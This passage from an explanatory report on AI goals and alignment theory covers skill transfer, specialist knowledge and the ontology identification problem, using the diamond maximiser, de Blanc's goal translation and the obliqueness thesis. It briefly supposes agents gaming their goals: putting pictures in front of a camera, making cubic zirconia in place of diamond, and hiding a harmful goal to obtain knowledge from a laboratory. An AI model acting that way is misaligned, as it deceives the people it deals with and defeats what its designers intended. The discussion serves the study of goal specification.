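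The two findings fit together if general ability is partly an ability to learn. Suppose a woman learns everything twice as fast as her brother, and each of them spends 1,000 hours on chess and 1,000 on the violin. She ends up better at both, although her chess practice hasn't improved her violin playing. Among people who differ only in learning speed, chess and violin scores would be perfectly correlated even with no transfer between the two skills. The common factor in AI models' benchmark scores could have a similar explanation.

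Someone who has mastered chess still has all her violin practice ahead of her, and the violin might take ten times as long to learn. Correlations between mental tests, like those between benchmarks, can't show how much learning each goal requires, because they compare people, not goals. Transfer experiments do follow people to a new task, but they measure whether earlier training helps, not how much more people have to learn.

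People are also an imperfect guide to machines. The training in these experiments was fairly short, and a chess master, unlike a machine, can't copy her skill to someone else.

### Skills that follow a worker to a new job

Wages provide evidence about much longer training. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used social security records to follow more than 100,000 German workers from 1975 to 2001. To measure how similar occupations are, they drew on surveys in which 30,000 employees described their tasks at work. A baker's tasks are close to a cook's, for example, while a banker's are very different from an unskilled construction worker's.

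What people learn at work can be divided into three parts. General experience is useful in any job, occupation-specific skill is useful in only one occupation, and task-specific skill carries over to other occupations to the extent that their tasks are similar. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker can therefore still use more of her skill than one who becomes a baker.

People who change jobs voluntarily may have found work that suits them better. To reduce this bias, Gathmann and Schönberg also studied workers who had lost their jobs because a plant closed. For university graduates in this group, they estimated that learning raised wages by 36% over the first ten years of work. General experience accounted for 46% of that growth, task-specific skill for 40% and occupation-specific skill for 14%. Task-specific skill accounted for less of the growth among workers without degrees, at 25%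 to 35%. In the version published in 2010, the highest estimate of the task-specific share was 52%.

A graduate who lost her job after ten years in one occupation would lose an estimated 12.3% of her wage if she moved to a similar occupation and 30.1% if she moved to a distant one.

This suggests that skills lose their value gradually as tasks become less similar, so the far-transfer experiments alone would understate how well skills transfer. But the 30.1% probably understates the loss from switching to a very different goal. The estimate is based on moves that people made, and employers only hire people who can do the job or learn it quickly. A banker could be hired as an unskilled labourer, for example, but not as a surgeon. Wages also measure what employers will pay for a skill, not how well someone can achieve a goal.

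### A general model against a chess program

In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a specialised chess program, has a rating of about 3600. By the standard formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is

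1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. A difference of 2,400 points gives o3 about one point in a million games. The figure is only a rough guide, because Carlsen's estimate was informal and chess programs have their own rating scale. Newer language models may also play much better. But o3 was one of the most capable general models of its time, and it was no match for a free program that runs on a laptop.

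The tournament's rules barred the models from using chess programs. Without that rule, a general model that can operate a computer could download Stockfish in a few minutes and play its moves. Volunteers have been improving Stockfish since 2008, and the model wouldn't have to repeat their work. It could win at chess almost as well as the specialist, although its own knowledge of chess would still be poor.

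This works because Stockfish already exists, anyone may use it, and chess has a clear input and output. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is also publicly available, but it depended on several decades of laboratory experiments. The version that DeepMind presented in 2020 had learned from about 170,000 structures determined in those experiments. If laboratories had not done them, an agent that wanted to know the shapes of proteins would have had to do many of them itself.

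### Which knowledge is hard to get?

We can therefore sort specialist knowledge by what a capable newcomer would have to do to acquire it.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How an agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Written down and public | The melting point of steel | Reads it |
| Tacit, learned only by practice | How hard to press when shaping a clay pot | Practises, or hires someone who has |
| Held by a few people | A company's secret recipe for an alloy | Buys it, wins the holders' trust or rediscovers it |
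| Available only from slow experiments | Whether an implant is safe after 20 years | Waits for the results |

If an agent reads very fast, the need for public knowledge causes little variation in its efficiency between goals. A person needs years to learn medicine but far less time to learn to make paperclips. If an agent can absorb the literature of either field in a day, the learning times differ by at most a day, and it may have read both before it received a goal. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought specialist knowledge was very hard to acquire, partly because their machines couldn't read like this.

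Tacit knowledge is harder to acquire because the people who have it can't fully explain it. Some of it can be made explicit. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that experts often couldn't list their rules in advance but could correct a program's mistakes, and that these corrections supplied most of the rules. For the rest, an agent needs practice. A robot maker could set a thousand robots to work on clay pots at once and copy whatever they learned to all the others, so practice might take much less time than it takes a potter. But this would use a lot of clay, and some skills, such as hostage negotiation, offer few chances to practise because nobody can arrange real cases for the purpose.

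When only a few people have the knowledge, how hard it is to get depends on whether they will share it. Even common-sense knowledge can be kept private. Cyc, a large collection of it, is proprietary, and in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* Marcus describes this as its biggest problem from an academic point of view. The people who have the knowledge may also care how it will be used. A laboratory might give its notes on a parasite to an agent that wants to cure malaria and refuse them to one that wants to spread it. Both agents need the same facts, but the second will have more trouble getting them unless it can hide its goal.

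Knowledge that comes from slow experiments can be hard to get, even for an agent with plenty of money and intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a million people couldn't find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second. Each experiment takes months or years, and only a moderate number are promising at any time. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but they need the results of one round to decide what to try in the next.

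So a goal can depend mainly on specialist knowledge without being any harder for a capable agent than other goals. Only the last three kinds could make an agent much less efficient at some goals than at others, and only when some goals require much more of them. Knowledge can also move from one kind to another. Once a laboratory publishes the results of a 20-year study, the next agent can read them in a minute. An agent that wants something people have long worked on may therefore get most of the specialist knowledge it needs with little effort, while one with an unusual goal may have to run the first experiments itself.

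### Two blue flowers

Suppose two equally capable agents each want to breed a plant with blue flowers. One works with a herb that flowers a year after sowing, and the other with a shrub that takes three years. Each agent has to grow two generations, one after the other, because it can't choose plants for the next cross until it sees their flowers. The rest of the work is the same for both agents, and consists of raising money, building greenhouses and studying genetics, which would take a small team of people 78 years.

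The table shows how long each project takes if an agent does this other work at different speeds. The plants always grow at the same rate.

| Speed of the other work | Herb | Shrub | Herb's time ÷ shrub's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human team | 80 years | 84 years | 95% |
| 10 times as fast | 9.8 years | 13.8 years | 71% |
| 100 times as fast | 2.8 years | 6.8 years | 41% |
| 1,000 times as fast | 2.1 years | 6.1 years | 34% |

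At human speed, the two goals just meet the 95% yardstick. As the agents get better at everything they have in common, the ratio falls towards one third, the ratio of the growing times. Both agents benefit, but the agent with the herb benefits more.

Planting ten times as many seeds would give an agent more flowers to choose from, but it wouldn't make them open sooner. The agent might find a way to make the shrub flower early, but finding it could take several generations of shrubs.

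How much the delay matters also depends on how we measure efficiency. If we count only work and materials, the shrub needs little more than the herb, because the agent mostly has to water it and can do other things while it grows. The shrub is a much less efficient goal if we count time, or if a rival could take over the market for blue flowers first.

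## What if the goal uses a concept that the world model lacks?

The agents breeding blue flowers could at least recognize a blue flower when one opened. Suppose instead that a woman tells a garden robot to pull up the dandelions. If the robot doesn't know whether any grow behind the shed, it lacks only a fact, and it can go and look. But if its world model describes the garden only as patches of color, height and moisture, it could know everything about the patches behind the shed without knowing how many dandelions are there. It lacks the concept of a dandelion, which the goal uses, and looking doesn't help because it doesn't know what to look for.

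A world model's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. An agent's objective has to assign a number to outcomes *as the model describes them*, which is why the forecast table for the meadow was useless to the angler who cared about water temperature.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a clear physical definition, which is carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that a programmer who knows this definition could still fail, because the programmer may be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of or may not know how the agent's model represents carbon.

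The difficulty with AIXI-tl, the theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its own inputs, is that we don't know how its model represents things. It considers every program up to a certain length and running time, and relies on those that best predict its sensor readings. One of these programs might simulate every atom nearby, but nobody would know where in the program to look for diamonds. A programmer could ask for *pictures* of diamonds, since these arrive through the camera, but then the agent could just put pictures in front of the camera.

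Arbital therefore describes a hypothetical agent whose models all have a readable format. These models represent the world as made of classical atoms, the way chemists did before anyone knew about the nucleus. Each atom has a number for its element and a list of its neighbors, so a short program can count diamond by looking for carbon atoms (type 6) with exactly four carbon neighbors.

But no model in this format correctly describes our universe, where atoms have parts that obey quantum mechanics. The simplest classical explanation for quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would try to make diamond in the imaginary world outside this computer and wouldn't care about diamonds on Earth. It would behave exactly like an agent that believes in quantum worlds but gives every outcome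 in them the same utility, because in both cases quantum worlds don't affect which action scores highest.

Most agents would face the problem long before they discovered new physics. A practical agent thinks about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. If the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a program that searches for the old representation may find nothing.

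### How to connect the goal to the model

Arbital suggests several methods, which fit together roughly as follows.

1. The designer restricts the agent to models whose parts have a known meaning, such as objects that cause changes in other objects.
2. The designer describes what diamond should look like in such a model, or supplies labelled photographs of diamonds.
3. A program searches the model for whatever fits the description or caused the photographs.
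4. If several things fit, the agent asks the designer which one counts.
5. The planner estimates how much of that thing each plan would produce.
6. Whenever the model changes, the program repeats the search.

Any of these steps can fail. A model with readable parts might represent the world as a machine that runs an unreadable program. Photographs of diamonds might also fit a broader category of clear, sparkling stones that includes cut glass. To ask the designer, the agent needs a concept of the designer, which it could lose in the same way.

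New knowledge can also leave the original goal ambiguous in new cases. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since knowing everything about its brain wouldn't settle how much we should care about it. The decision matters little for diamond because about 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, so an agent that counted only carbon-12 could still get about 99% of the highest possible score.

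A commenter on the page argued that the problem comes from the choice of example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the model by hand. If an agent instead learns what a word refers to from its observations, it can use the same process to find the referent again after its model of physics changes. The commenter reported that Bostrom had independently made the same objection. The objection works well against handwritten definitions, but the agent would still have to learn to identify diamonds and not just pictures of diamonds. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about the outside world seems to be a real problem.

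### Translating an old goal into a new model

Another approach is to translate the whole goal when the model changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried this for models with a finite number of states, where each action changes the state with known probabilities and each state produces certain sensor readings. He looked for a function *φ* that matches each new state *s* to old states *o*. The utility of a new state is then

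U(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*)

where *φ*(*o* | *s*) is the degree to which *s* counts as *o*, and the degrees for each new state add up to 1.

To find *φ*, de Blanc also used a second function that translates old states into new ones. For example, to predict what happens when it steps left, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. If the two functions are good, this will closely match the new model's prediction. De Blanc made this comparison for every action and for the sensor readings, in both directions, and had a program adjust the functions to minimize the total mismatch.

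His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four locations, and then discovers that there are five. The program found this translation:

| Location in the new model | What it counts as in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Location 5 therefore has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

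The translation is less convincing if the agent's goal was to stand at location 3 of the old corridor, which was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these are different places. The translation gives location 4 a utility of 1 and location 3 about half that, so the agent stands at location 4, one step from the right end. That is the wrong place if the programmer chose the old location because it was two steps from the left end. The old goal fit both descriptions, so the translation can't recover which one the programmer meant.

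De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It requires both models to have the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. His program also found several different solutions in ten runs, and he reported the best one.

### Maximising phlogiston

Some concepts turn out to refer to nothing. In the 18th century, many chemists thought that wood contained phlogiston, which escaped when the wood burned. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, asked whether a powerful agent could have the goal of maximising phlogiston and, if not, how paperclips are different. He also suggested that a paperclip maximiser might stretch its definition once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases have different answers, and pointed to the agent that believes only in classical atoms.

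By analogy with that agent, a phlogiston maximiser would act on whatever small chance it still gave to phlogiston's existence. Even if that chance was one in a million, the case where phlogiston exists would determine everything the agent did, because every action would score zero otherwise. The agent would almost certainly never make any phlogiston, but people paid to make it could do no better, so the example doesn't refute strong orthogonality.

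The agent could instead replace phlogiston with something real. Chemists thought phlogiston was what made wood burn, so the agent might count combustible material and plant forests. They also thought it was what escaped from burning wood, so the agent might count carbon dioxide and water vapor, which make up most of what escapes, and burn forests. The agent's knowledge of chemistry doesn't determine which substitute it should choose.

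Geraschenko argued more broadly that a vast range of possible minds doesn't guarantee a mind for every goal, just as there are infinitely many integers but none with two different prime factorisations. He expected that great cognitive power would restrict an agent's goals in some way. Yudkowsky agreed that the number of possible minds doesn't prove orthogonality, but thought his other arguments for it were stronger. One modest restriction may be that an agent with a goal about phlogiston, once it learns chemistry, must either change the goal or spend its life on a possibility it has almost ruled out.

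### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that such changes are normal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she argues that as agents become more intelligent, their values change, but they don't all end up with the same ones. She therefore rejects both strong orthogonality, which holds that an agent's goals can stay the same however much it learns, and what she calls the diagonality thesis, which holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

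One of her reasons is that agents express their values using concepts, which change as the agents learn. Evolution gave people desires for food and social acceptance long before anyone knew physics, and some people who learn physics start to doubt that free will or morality exists. She suggests that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and may seem an unnatural category to much more advanced ones.

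Taylor also argues that an agent's behavior doesn't reveal how much of it comes from beliefs and how much from values. Suppose a man gives rain half the odds his sister does, but everything that happens on a rainy day matters twice as much to him as it does to her. They will always make the same choices. This limits what an observer can infer, but a programmer could still store an agent's probabilities and utilities separately.

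Taylor uses *logical induction*, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, to model a mind with limited computing power. The method could settle on almost any probability for a statement that can't be proved or disproved. But it keeps adjusting that probability to fit the ones it assigns to other statements, so the probability still depends on its reasoning. She thinks values behave in a similar way.

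One commenter replied that weak orthogonality survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to have any coherent goal if its concepts closely match reality. Taylor had guessed that the angle between intelligence and values is only about three degrees, while this commenter suspected 60. Taylor admits that nobody has defined how to measure this angle, so both figures are little more than impressions.

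Another commenter hoped for a general method for translating goals from any ontology to any other, and thought that Taylor's failure to find one was weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answered that real theories don't fit together neatly, so any translation has to distort something. Newton's physics, for example, isn't just a less detailed version of Einstein's. One could look for the translation with the least distortion, but she thinks choosing how to measure distortion would be more like a preference than a matter of rationality. The corridor example supports her on this point, because "two steps from the left" and "one step from the right" are equally faithful to the old goal.

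Strong orthogonality could be true even if Taylor is right that values change with learning, because people paid by aliens to make paperclips would also have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip. But they could ask the aliens about doubtful cases, while an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake may have nobody to ask.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The problem would be smaller if nearly every good learner ended up with a concept of diamond. johnswentworth expects something like this, because any learner would benefit from tracking the few summary quantities through which distant things affect each other. This view is known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

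Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Better language networks also tended to have representations more similar to those of vision networks, even though they had learned from text rather than images. Huh and colleagues allowed for exceptions where the senses differ, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its color.

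To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers use pictures with captions. For each pair, they list the ten other pictures that the vision network represents most similarly to the pair's picture, and the ten other captions that the language network represents most similarly to its caption. They then count how many pairs are on both lists. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,024 pairs at a time in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*. The table gives some of their results. The Wikipedia figures come from the layers that matched best.

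| Networks compared | Pictures or captions from | Shared neighbors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | Any source | 0.1 |
| Vision and language | Wikipedia | 1.4 |
| Vision and language | Two sets with careful captions | More than 3 |
| Two language networks | Wikipedia | About 5 |
| Two vision networks | Wikipedia | 5.4 |

Networks trained on separate kinds of data therefore agree far more than chance would predict, but most of their neighbors still differ. Caption quality matters a great deal. With careful captions, 21 language models' similarity to a vision network correlated at 0.66 with their scores on a broad knowledge test and at 0.73 with their scores on science questions. With noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation with the knowledge test was 0.46. Huh and colleagues had found that more similar models also scored better on GSM8K, the school maths test, but Herbst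 and colleagues found no significant correlation with that test.

Other researchers question what such scores measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores even if its concepts don't match another network's any better. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items are close neighbors, but not on how close they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that four studies applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that two networks represent the same thing.

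These results are also weak evidence about agents with unusual training. All the networks in the table learned from pictures or text that people had selected, which may be why they share human concepts. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions. A model trained for one reward may also discard any concept that isn't needed to get that reward.

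Even a good match may not be good enough for a maximiser. Cubic zirconia looks much like diamond and is much cheaper to make. Someone sorting photographs would rarely notice if a network put the two in one category, but an agent that wanted as much of that category as possible would make only cubic zirconia.

### How large is the problem?

For ordinary physical goals, adding the missing concept probably takes a modest amount of work. Goldsmiths went on making gold rings after physicists discovered the atomic nucleus, because the new theory agreed with the old one about nearly everything goldsmiths handle. An agent may need labelled examples and some decisions about odd cases, but it can then reuse a concept such as carbon for thousands of other goals.

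Goals about people's preferences are harder. Suppose the woman tells her robot to pull up the weeds instead of the dandelions. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, so the robot needs a model of her as well as of the garden. If she dislikes nettles but doesn't know that butterflies breed on them, should the robot follow her present opinion or the one she would have if she knew? More facts about her can help it predict both opinions, but they don't determine which it should follow. In a garden it can ask her, but asking is much less useful when she can't understand the plans she has to judge. Arbital reports Christiano's related worry that perhaps only goals about an agent's inputs can be supervised well enough to remain stable, which might exclude goals that are good for people.

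When no sensor detects something directly, the difficulty depends on whether it leaves any trace. Nobody has seen the center of the sun, but its temperature affects things that instruments can measure, so a good model will include it. Holy water is chemically identical to other water, so distinguishing the two would not improve the predictions of a model trained only to predict laboratory results. If a bottle of each stands on a shelf, de Blanc's method could match the holy water in the old model to the ordinary water in the new one without making any prediction worse. The agent could keep track by remembering which bottle a priest had blessed, but only if somebody had built that distinction into its model. Even then, if the bottles got mixed up while the agent wasn't looking, no instrument could identify the holy water.

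Once an agent has the concept of holy water, it can easily get some, because it needs only water and a willing priest. So a goal can be hard to specify but easy to pursue, or the reverse. The goal-specific cost *s*(*g*) includes both specifying and pursuing the goal, and the table gives rough guesses for some of the goals in this report.

| Goal | Cost of specifying it | Cost of pursuing it once specified |
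|---|---|---|
| A file whose hash is all zeros | Almost none, since one line of code is enough | Far beyond any computer |
| As much diamond as possible | Moderate, with some odd cases to decide | Mostly energy, carbon and equipment |
| A garden without weeds | High at first, then regular questions | Low |
| More holy water | High for a model that knows only chemistry | Very low |
| More phlogiston | No faithful specification exists | Depends on the substitute |

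Better planning and greater resources mainly make a goal easier to pursue. They may make the goal harder to specify, because an agent that learns faster will change its concepts more often, and each change may require repairing the connection between the goal and the model.
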